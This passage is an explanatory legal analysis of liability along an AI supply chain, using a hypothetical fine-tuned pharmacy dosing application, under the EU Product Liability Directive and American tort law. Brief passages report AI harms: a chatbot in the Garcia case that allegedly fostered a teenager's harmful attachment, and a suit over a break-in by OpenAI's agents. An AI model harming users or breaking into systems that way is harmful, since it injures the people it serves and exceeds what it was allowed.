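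## Who pays under the EU Product Liability Directive

The patient in the pharmacy example can't claim compensation under the AI Act. The EU's rules on compensation for defective products are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a law from 1985. The directive imposes strict liability, so under Article 10(1) the patient has to prove only the injury, a defect in the product and the causal link between them.

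Skipping a test therefore doesn't by itself make a company liable. But test records can still show which component was defective and when it became so, and the companies can use them when they argue over how much of the compensation each should pay.

### Products and losses covered

Article 4 lists software as a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this includes AI systems, whether people install them or use them over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, also according to the recitals. The directive doesn't mention model weights, but a component can be any item, "tangible or intangible", integrated into a product, so the models inside the pharmacy's application almost certainly qualify as components.

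The integrator might argue that a recommended dose is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument about a newspaper that had printed harmful health advice. The argument looks weaker for an application, because its own software produced the dose, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's advice. The directive's recitals also describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

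Article 6 limits the losses that people can claim for:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination, loss of privacy or purely financial loss, if there is no other damage |
| Damage to property | The defective product itself, and property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Data used for professional purposes |

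The patient could claim medical costs and lost wages, as well as compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it. A health insurer that has paid for the treatment may be able to take over that part of the claim. The pharmacy chain couldn't claim for lost customers, because only natural persons have a right to compensation. National laws cannot cap the amount of compensation.

### When and where the rules apply

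The directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a later correction changed the original wording, "after 9 December". An application already on sale by then stays under the old rules until somebody modifies it substantially, which makes it a new product. Replacing its language model might well count as a substantial modification.

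The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had passed theirs by late summer, according to Reed Smith. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October.

Many other countries will be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted 13 countries, including France and Spain, that had reported no significant progress by early November. On 19 November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would apply from 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). On 4 December, Ireland still had no published draft (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), and Austria's government had no bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*,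 2026).

In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a company. The courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough for software to count as a product.

In the pharmacy example, all four companies are in the EU and released their products after 8 December in a country with the new rules. If the base developer were outside the EU, the patient could also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

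### Which of the four companies can be liable

The integrator is the easiest party for the patient to claim against. It made the application, and Article 8(1) makes it liable for defects in any component that it built in or allowed someone else to build in. It therefore can't defeat the patient's claim by blaming the fine-tuner.

The patient must still show that the application was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public at large is entitled to expect. The directive sets no acceptable failure rate. A court would consider what the application was for and who would use it, and would probably expect a dosing tool not to recommend an overdose in answer to an ordinary question. A warning to "check all doses" wouldn't be enough, because the recitals say that warnings alone can't make a defective product safe. If a court has already found one item defective, another court may treat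 items from the same production series as defective too. This could matter a good deal for software, because every copy of a version is the same.

The fine-tuner and the base developer are each liable only if their own component was defective and made the application defective. The rerun produced no failures on the base model and 12 on the fine-tuned one, which suggests that the defect came from the fine-tuner's component.

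The pharmacy chain probably isn't liable under the directive, because it only used the application. It would count as a manufacturer if it had put its own brand on the application or developed it for its own use. If it had supplied the application to patients, it would be a distributor. The patient could then ask the chain to name either a liable company in the EU or its own supplier, and the chain would be liable if it didn't do so within a month.

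The pharmacist may also have been careless in not noticing the overdose. Under Article 13, that wouldn't reduce what the integrator owes the patient, although the patient's own carelessness could.

### When fine-tuning is a substantial modification

Article 8(2) treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it to use. Product safety laws may define what is substantial. Where they don't, a modification is substantial under Article 4(18) if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

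The rise from 0 to 12 failures is good evidence that the risk increased. The other condition, that the change was not foreseen, depends partly on the base developer's risk assessment. If the developer predicted there that medical fine-tuning would make dosing answers less reliable, the fine-tuner could argue that the modification wasn't substantial. The AI Act's one-third computing threshold probably wouldn't help the fine-tuner, since it concerns who must document a general-purpose model.

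Open licences raise a further difficulty. Article 4(5) defines the manufacturer's control to include modifications that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. Read literally, the definition would put fine-tuning by others within the base developer's control. Article 11(2) would then stop the base developer from arguing that the defect arose after release, and it could have to pay for harm caused by a change it never knew about.

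A court might well reject that reading. The recitals give the example of an appliance maker that agrees to let another company supply updates, which is a much closer arrangement than a licence to strangers. Under the recitals, a manufacturer also doesn't consent to the addition of a component just by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. But an open licence goes further than failing to forbid something, so the point is arguable.

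The fine-tuner probably counts as a manufacturer in either case, because it developed a new model that became a component of the application. The classification mainly affects which defences the fine-tuner can use.

### Getting hold of the evidence

The patient is unlikely to have any of the test records. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The defendant can ask for the claimant's evidence in the same way.

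According to the recitals, the defendant may have to create a new document by compiling or classifying the evidence it already has. A court could therefore order the fine-tuner to list every safety test it ran on the model with digest 7be1..., but apparently not to run a new one. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Denmark's draft law, which expressly allows orders for newly compiled documents, with Finland's, which covers only how existing evidence is presented.

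The directive's disclosure rule applies only to the parties to the case. A patient who sues only the integrator therefore can't use it to get the fine-tuner's test results or the deployment log, which the pharmacy chain may have. Germany's new law also lets the court order third parties to disclose evidence. A&O Shearman explains that third parties may refuse in order to protect a trade secret. If a secret is in dispute, the court can appoint an expert to examine material such as training data, and at first only the other side's lawyers get access.

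### When a court presumes a defect

Article 10 contains five presumptions that help claimants. The defendant can rebut any of them.

| Provision | What the patient must establish | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| 10(2)(b) | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
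| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, the causal link or both |

If the integrator ignores a court order to hand over its test records, the court must presume that the application was defective. In Germany, a third party that refuses may face penalties, but its refusal doesn't lead to this presumption.

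Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has, so the presumption in Article 10(2)(a) applies to a company that hides a bad dosing safety test, but apparently not to one that never tested. Missing safety logs are different because, under the recitals, a product that can't record its operation as the law requires counts as breaking a mandatory safety rule.

If a company has no records, its patient may have to rely on Article 10(4). The recitals list machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty, and under them the claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works or why this makes proof hard. The patient would still need to show that a defect was likely. The rerun would help show this, as long as somebody had kept a copy of the fine-tuned model. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulty test, which may make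 it easier for patients there to meet, though the directive doesn't clearly allow this.

### The component maker's defence

A company must prove any defence it raises, so one without records may be unable to use a defence that would otherwise apply. Under Article 11(1)(f), the maker of a defective component is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from that product's manufacturer.

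The fine-tuner's chances would depend on why the application recommended the overdose:

| Finding | Fine-tuner's chances |
|---|---|
| The application sent the patient's weight in pounds to a model that expects kilograms | Good, because the application's design caused the error |
| The integrator had told the fine-tuner to train the model always to give a number | Good, if this instruction caused the overdose |
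| The fine-tuned model recommends the overdose by itself when given correct facts | Poor |

The rerun suggests the last of these, since the fine-tuned model failed 12 prompts when tested without the rest of the application. The fine-tuner could reply that any language model makes mistakes, so the integrator's design was flawed because it didn't check each dose with separate software. But the directive doesn't explain how to treat a defect with two causes, and a court may be reluctant to excuse the maker of a component that was itself unsafe.

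The fine-tuner would have a better argument if its bill of materials had included the line "dosing safety not tested after fine-tuning". The integrator would then have chosen to use the model for a purpose that the fine-tuner had said was untested. The warning wouldn't defeat a claim from the public over a defective application, but it could help show that the mistake was the integrator's choice of component.

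The base developer can also try this defence by arguing that the later training was part of the design of someone else's product. It has a simpler defence in Article 11(1)(c), which requires it to show that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. Its dated test and the clean rerun both support this.

The patient could answer that fine-tuning is a foreseeable use of freely available weights, so a model that easily becomes unsafe under ordinary fine-tuning is already defective when released. Experiments have shown that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model unsafe, so it is hard to call the problem unforeseeable. It is less clear that the public is entitled to expect better, since developers don't yet have a reliable way to prevent it. If a court accepted the patient's argument, many open models would be defective.

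A company can also escape liability under Article 11(1)(e) if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The fine-tuner could hardly rely on this defence, because a few hundred dosing prompts would have revealed the defect. Having no dosing expert doesn't help the fine-tuner, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge available. Some countries restrict the defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it.

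### What "part" means in a fine-tuned model

Under Article 11(1)(g), a company that has substantially modified someone else's product escapes liability if it proves that the defect relates to "a part of the product not affected by the modification". The recitals connect this rule with repair and refurbishment. For example, a workshop that fits a new motor to a used bicycle can use this defence if the original handlebars snap, provided that the extra speed and weight didn't contribute.

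Fine-tuning has no equivalent of the handlebars, since it may change every weight and nobody can tell which ones produce a dose. There are at least three ways to interpret "part":

- **Weights.** If the parts are the individual weights, full fine-tuning leaves few or none unaffected, and the fine-tuner couldn't prove that the defect was in the remaining ones. An adapter leaves the original file unchanged, but the rule concerns parts that are *affected*, and the adapter changes what those weights produce.
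- **Components.** A court could treat the whole model as one part, and things like the program that loads it as others. The fine-tuner would then escape if the defect was in a loading program it had never touched, but not if it was in the model's answers.
- **Behaviour.** A court could ask whether fine-tuning changed the model's dosing answers. If both models gave the same wrong dose equally often, the fine-tuner would escape.

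A before-and-after test could establish the defence for a model's answers only under the behavioural reading. That reading also fits the recitals' aim of apportioning risk fairly, because it would spare the fine-tuner from paying for an error that was already in the model. However, people don't normally call a behaviour a part of a product, and the result would depend on how narrowly the court defined the behaviour. For example, fine-tuning might leave a model's answers about adult doses unchanged but make its answers about children's doses worse.

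Treating the model as one part fits the directive's wording better and would be easier for courts to apply. The fine-tuner would have to pay the patient even for an error inherited from the base model, but could then try to recover the money from the base developer. No court has ruled on the question, since the directive doesn't yet apply to any product.

In the pharmacy example, the defence should fail on all three readings. The base model passed the 12 prompts that the fine-tuned model failed, so fine-tuning affected the dosing answers too. Also, only companies that count as modifiers under Article 8(2) can use the defence, so the fine-tuner can't use it if the open licence puts the modification within the base developer's control.

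### Free weights from a company that sells access

Article 2(2) excludes open-source software if it was "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". The volunteer who maintains numparse is therefore not liable under the directive. If a fault in numparse caused an overdose, the integrator would be liable, because the integrator put numparse into a commercial product.

The base developer is a harder case, because it gives its weights away but earns money from a hosted copy of the same model. It could rely on the "or" in "developed or supplied" and argue that the free supply was non-commercial even if the development wasn't. The recitals support this argument a little. Their two examples of commercial supply are charging a price and collecting personal data for most purposes, and downloading the weights may involve neither.

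The arguments against the exclusion seem stronger. Article 4(7) expressly covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, and the recitals give promotional supply as an example. Free weights can attract customers to the paid service, and the company presumably trained the model with that business in mind. The recitals also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code. Weights are not source code, and a developer may publish them while keeping its training code and data private. A court would therefore probably hold that the directive applies, though a university that published a model without selling anything would have a much better case for exclusion.

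The base developer can probably sell hosted access and keep the AI Act's open-source exemption from documentation duties, but selling access may well make it liable for defects. Open licences usually disclaim all liability, but under Article 15 of the Directive such a clause has no effect on the patient's claim.

If the exclusion did apply, a fine-tuner that paid compensation for an error inherited from the base model would have no claim against the base developer under the directive. In the pharmacy example, this makes little difference because the base model was probably not defective.

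### Dividing the bill

Under Article 12(1), companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. The patient can collect full compensation from the integrator, which can then seek recourse from the fine-tuner under Article 14. National law, not the directive, determines each company's share. Under German law, for instance, the shares have traditionally depended on who mainly caused the damage.

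Suppose the integrator pays the patient €120,000, which the patient keeps however a court later divides the loss between the integrator and the fine-tuner. If the integrator has copies of both models, it can show that the failures began with the fine-tuning. The fine-tuner can reply that the integrator relied on a test of a different model. If the court assigns 70 per cent of the loss to the fine-tuner, the integrator recovers €84,000. If nobody kept the fine-tuned model and the court splits the loss equally for lack of evidence, the integrator recovers €60,000.

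The integrator may already have agreed not to seek recourse from its software supplier. Article 12(2) allows this if the supplier is a small business, which in EU law means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. Many fine-tuners would qualify. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany's draft law left this rule out because German contract law already allowed such agreements.

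| Company | With good records | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Pays the patient, then can prove the fine-tuner's share. The same records show that it relied on an outdated test | Pays the patient and may recover less |
| Fine-tuner | Probably liable, though a stated limit on dosing use could reduce its share | Probably unable to prove a defence. If the model is gone, the patient may benefit from Article 10(4) |
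| Base developer | Can show that the model it released is the one that passed | Can rerun the test on the public weights, but may have to prove that nobody has changed them since |
| Pharmacy chain | Can show which version answered and what its staff checked | Still outside the directive, but in a weaker position if the patient claims negligence |

The companies should keep these records for a long time. Under Articles 16 and 17, the patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, so the fine-tuner's period may end well after the base developer's.

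### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault led to the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

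The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive matters most for losses that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. Someone who loses their savings by following an AI system's financial advice, for example, must rely on a contract or on national rules about fault. Those rules may require proof of how the company's carelessness affected the system's output, which the proposal would have made easier to show.

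The patient is better off, because the integrator is strictly liable. But if the integrator is bankrupt and the fine-tuner has no money, the patient may have to sue the pharmacy chain for negligence, without the presumptions in Article 10. The patient would then have to prove that a careful pharmacist would have caught the overdose, and the chain would have to hand over its log only if national procedure required it.

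## Who pays under American law

If the patient in the pharmacy example lived in the United States, who pays would depend partly on the state. American injury law comes mostly from state courts and legislatures, and there is no national equivalent of the EU's Product Liability Directive. Courts often follow the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, but they don't have to.

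The patient could sue for negligence, strict product liability or both. But strict liability here applies only to products, and American courts haven't settled whether an AI system is one.

### Whether an AI system counts as a product

Courts usually refuse to treat ideas and words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a strict liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to work as designed.

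Courts have disagreed about whether apps are products. A Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product because the plaintiff blamed the app itself for distracting a driver. A California court found Facebook more like a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims arising from its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims arising from the ideas expressed in it.

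That distinction is a problem for the pharmacy's patient, because a wrong number in the application's output caused the injury. As in Europe, the integrator could argue that the number is only information. The patient could reply that a dosing application is a technical tool, like a chart, and that its design lacked a separate check to block excessive doses.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If courts agree, plaintiffs will lose their strict liability claims against OpenAI but can still sue it for negligence.

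Strict liability also covers only commercial distribution. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan considers it arguable that a company distributes open weights commercially if it hopes to profit from giving them away. Without such a motive, strict liability almost certainly doesn't apply. As under the EU directive, the patient has a fair argument that the free copy was commercial too, because the base developer also offers paid hosting.

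Where strict liability applies, the patient must still show a defect. Under one California test, if the patient shows that the design caused the harm, the company is liable unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible and affordable. A separate dose check would probably qualify as such a design. Ramakrishnan argues that the test suits model weights less well, because developers discover weights through training instead of designing them. A claim that a company didn't test its model fits more naturally under negligence.

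### The component-parts rule

Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* covers companies that supply part of someone else's product. A supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

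A company that supplies a sound component and leaves the integration to its customer is not liable if the customer builds something dangerous with it. Otherwise, a valve maker would have to understand every customer's business.

Ordinary cooperation doesn't count as substantial participation. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a federal court in Florida held that designing seats together with Saturn did not by itself make a company a substantial participant in integrating them into Saturn's cars.

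### What the Garcia complaint alleged against Google

*Garcia* is the main test so far of whether this rule reaches an upstream AI company. The complaint traced the product back to LaMDA, a conversational language model that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked on at Google. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, after employees raised concerns that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words.

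The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and specialised chips, and received a note convertible into shares. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its language model. Google also rehired both founders.

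Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, started using the app in April 2023 and became deeply attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

Google asked the judge to dismiss the claims, arguing that it was only an investor and service provider and had not made or distributed the app.

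### What the May 2025 order allowed

At this stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true and decide whether they could support her claims. The order of 21 May 2025 let the case against Google continue on two theories.

On the component-parts theory, the judge held that Google hadn't supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the model underlying the app "was invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. The judge found these allegations sufficient to treat Google as a possible supplier.

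The judge also found enough in the complaint to suggest that Google had substantially participated in the integration, because it alleged that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. The alleged defect was the language model's humanlike manner, which encouraged Sewell to take its words too seriously.

The reasoning about chips is weak. Computing power isn't the model, and renting it out isn't obviously the same as helping to integrate a model into an app. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* presents the order as a warning to the whole supply chain, including cloud and hardware companies. That seems too broad, since few suppliers have employed their customer's founders, built an early version of its model and invested in the company.

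The other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires the supplier to know of the wrongdoing and to give substantial help. It isn't enough that the supplier *should* have known. Garcia relied on internal Google reports about LaMDA's dangers, and the judge accepted that one could infer from them that Google actually knew the app was defective. Routine business services don't count as substantial help, but the complaint described services that Google had tailored to Character Technologies' needs.

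The judge also allowed the negligence claims, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The judge discussed the defendants together on this point, so the order offers little guidance on what care a supplier owes by itself. The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

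### What the settlement left undecided

Google never had to answer these allegations with evidence. A spokesperson said Google "did not create, design, or manage Character.AI's app or any component part of ...", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In July 2025, the judge refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to a National Law Review article on the ChatGPT cases.

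In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case. Dawn reported that the agreement also covered suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the terms were secret. The Florida court dismissed her case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

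No court therefore decided whether Google's technology was in the app, whether Google knew the app was defective, or whether supplying computing power can make a company a participant in the design. The order doesn't bind other courts, and lawyers disagree about whether it settled if the app is a product. Ramakrishnan cites it as holding that such chatbots are products, while defence lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, say the question remained open.

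### Rulings since the settlement

No 2026 ruling seems to have gone further on the liability of upstream suppliers. Most of the year's prominent cases concern a company that both trains the model and runs the application. For example, the Superior Court of California's order of 3 February in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings together suits over psychological harm from ChatGPT. OpenAI is responsible for both the model and the product, so the plaintiffs don't need the component-parts rule.

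In April a federal judge let a related suit against OpenAI proceed, but the ruling dealt only with whether the family could sue in state and federal court at the same time (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In May Google asked a court to dismiss another suicide case, arguing that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

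A social media case may have more influence. On 9 June, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was substantial evidence that design features had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content. Meta expects an appeals court to overturn the ruling, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. If the ruling survives, it will support the distinction between design and content that the judge in *Garcia* drew.

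Employment law offers another way to hold a supplier liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in 2024 allowed the plaintiff to proceed with a claim that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. That theory fits a vendor that helps choose among job applicants better than it fits one that publishes model weights.

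### Warning an intermediary

A supplier may also be liable for failing to warn about a danger. The base developer and the fine-tuner can't realistically warn a patient they will never meet, but in some circumstances courts let a supplier rely on someone in between to pass on the warning.

The best-known version is the *learned intermediary* doctrine. A maker of prescription medicines normally meets its duty by warning the doctor, who can weigh the risks for each patient. A broader *sophisticated intermediary* doctrine covers sales to businesses. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about raw asbestos, California's Supreme Court set two conditions for using this defense. The supplier must have warned the buyer adequately, or have sold to a buyer that it knew or should have known was aware of the danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn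 the people at risk.

The line "dosing safety not tested after fine-tuning" would have helped the fine-tuner meet the first condition. Without it, the fine-tuner would have to argue that the integrator already knew fine-tuning could undo a safety result. That argument would be plausible if the integrator were a specialist AI company, but less so if it were a small software firm. A court might also find the fine-tuner's reliance on the integrator unreasonable if the fine-tuner knew that the integrator planned to sell dosing advice without testing it.

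The integrator could argue that the pharmacist was the learned intermediary, because pharmacists are trained to notice wrong doses. But courts have mainly applied that doctrine to prescribers. A general instruction to check every dose also gives the pharmacist no idea which answers are unreliable, and a warning usually doesn't excuse a company for a danger it could easily have designed out.

### Changes made after release

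Strict liability traditionally requires the product to reach the user without substantial change. States differ on what happens when the change was foreseeable.

New York law has favoured manufacturers when a customer modifies a product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer cut a hole in its safety gate. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for a defective design, despite evidence that it knew what the employer was doing. In many other states, a manufacturer may still be liable for a modification that it should have foreseen.

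Even New York later held, in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), that a manufacturer may have to warn against a foreseeable modification. That case concerned a meat grinder whose safety guard someone had removed.

The developer of the pharmacy's base model would have a strong defense against a design claim under the New York rule, since the dosing failures appeared only after fine-tuning. Its defense would be weaker in a state that uses a foreseeability test, because both the fine-tuning and its risks were foreseeable. In either kind of state, a statement that the dosing result doesn't cover models with further training would help the developer defend against a failure-to-warn claim.

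### California's AB 316

A company might also try to blame the model, arguing that it acted unpredictably and that no human caused the harm. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

"Developed, modified, or used" covers all four companies in the pharmacy example, but each can still dispute causation or foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. For instance, the fine-tuner can't argue in its defence that its model caused the overdose on its own, but it can argue that the integrator should have checked the dose.

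It isn't clear how often the forbidden defence would have worked. Blycha and colleagues mention a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Defendants may be more tempted to use the defence when an AI agent acts without step-by-step instructions. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports on a September suit that tries to hold OpenAI responsible for a break-in by its agents. OpenAI ran those agents itself, so the case is unlikely to show how a court would divide blame along a supply chain.

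### Federal bills

Several proposals in Congress would divide liability more explicitly. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that developers could be liable on four grounds: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, and strict liability. An injured person claiming defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible.

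A deployer would be liable for intentional misuse or for a substantial modification that the developer hadn't authorised. Otherwise, it could ask to leave the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction. The bill would therefore shift claims from deployers to developers. The pharmacy chain, which modified nothing, could probably leave the case if the injured patient could sue a solvent developer and the chain had done nothing wrong itself.

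The fine-tuner would be harder to classify. It made changes that the open licence authorised, so it might escape liability for an unauthorised modification unless a court treated it as the developer of a new model. The EU directive raises a similar difficulty.

Three newer proposals focus on the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives. The act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

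The SAFE AI Act's rule might not help the pharmacy's patient, because the base model may be too small to fall under a law for frontier models, and a wrong answer to a pharmacist may not count as an "action". None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### State laws on developers and deployers

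State laws divide duties in different ways, and few of them give an injured person a new right to compensation.

| Law | Status | Duties along the chain | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody who developed, modified or used an AI can plead its autonomy | Applies in existing lawsuits but creates no new claim |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | The operator of a companion chatbot must take safety measures, such as a suicide-prevention protocol | Injured users can sue |
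| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | Developers and deployers must avoid certain intentional harms | The state attorney general |
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Start postponed in 2025 to 30 June 2026 | Developers must give deployers documentation, and deployers must assess the system's impact | The state attorney general |

Colorado's original law came closest to the EU's approach of requiring information to flow down the chain. Developers had to tell deployers about known risks and how they had evaluated the system. But the law addressed discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and health care, so it wouldn't have compensated the patient for an overdose. Its history of delays is a good reason to check for later amendments before relying on the 2024 text.

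Under the Texas law, a defendant that discovers a violation through its own tests can use that discovery as a defence against the state's penalties, but not against a patient's negligence claim.

### Proving that a missing test caused the harm

To win in negligence, the patient must prove both that the fine-tuner carelessly skipped a dosing test and that a test would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that the second point will often be too hard to prove with opaque AI models, and favours strict liability instead. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a federal appeals court ruled that if an act was negligent because it raised the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may infer that the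 negligence caused it.

The pharmacy's patient has better evidence than most plaintiffs, because the test prompts already existed and even a short retest would probably have caught the problem. The fine-tuner could still argue that it would have released the model even if it had known about the problem, but that argument would make the fine-tuner look worse. The patient must also link the model's failures to this particular overdose.

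### How test records help and hurt each company

American plaintiffs can usually demand documents from the defendants and from companies outside the lawsuit, so the patient has a good chance of getting records from the whole supply chain. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects test results, monitoring data and change histories to be central evidence in AI product cases.

Bloomberg Government calls recorded test results a "crucial defense". Ramakrishnan points out that they can also help the plaintiff prove causation and show that the company knew of the risk. In the pharmacy example, the same document could sometimes help both sides.

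| Company | A record that helps | A record that shows knowledge of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | The dated dosing test, with a digest matching the released weights | An internal test in which fine-tuned copies gave unsafe doses |
| Fine-tuner | A notice to the integrator that nobody had retested dosing safety | The same notice, if the fine-tuner knew about the planned dosing application |
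| Integrator | A release file explaining why it relied on the published test | An alert that the tested and shipped models had different digests, which staff overrode |
| Pharmacy chain | A log showing that pharmacists checked the recommended doses | Earlier log entries in which pharmacists had corrected overdoses |

The base developer is in the strongest position. The clean test and rerun suggest that its component wasn't defective, and it took no part in building the application. The passage in *Garcia* about public technology offers it only limited support, however, because that passage concerned technology similar to what Google had published, whereas the pharmacy's application contains weights derived directly from the base developer's. Its position would be weaker if it had hosted the model and helped the integrator adapt it for dosing.

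The fine-tuner is more exposed because its own model failed the 12 prompts. It could argue that a general-purpose component isn't defective just because it performs badly at one task. That argument is reasonable if the fine-tuner sold the model for summarising documents, but not if it advertised the model for medical advice.

The integrator can't use the component-parts rule, since it made the finished product. Its reliance on the published test might help show that it took some care, but the test record names a different model. The pharmacy chain only used the application, so the patient would probably have to prove that its staff were careless.

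What a company knew can also increase the damages it owes. In California, a jury may add punitive damages if the patient proves by clear and convincing evidence that the company consciously disregarded people's safety. A fine-tuner that saw the 12 failures and shipped the model without telling anyone would be in far more danger of punitive damages than one that was perhaps careless in never running a dosing test. If an upstream company knew about the failures and kept giving the integrator tailored help, the patient could also try the aiding and abetting theory from *Garcia*.

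### Dividing the loss

Only some American states let the patient collect the full amount from any one liable company. Suppose a jury in a negligence case sets the loss at $300,000, made up of $200,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $100,000 for pain and suffering. It assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the fine-tuner (which is bankrupt), 30 per cent to the integrator and 10 per cent to the pharmacy chain.

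In Florida, each company generally pays only its own share in a negligence case, so the patient would get $120,000 from the other two. In California, either of them may have to pay all of the medical bills and lost wages, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering, so the patient would get $240,000.

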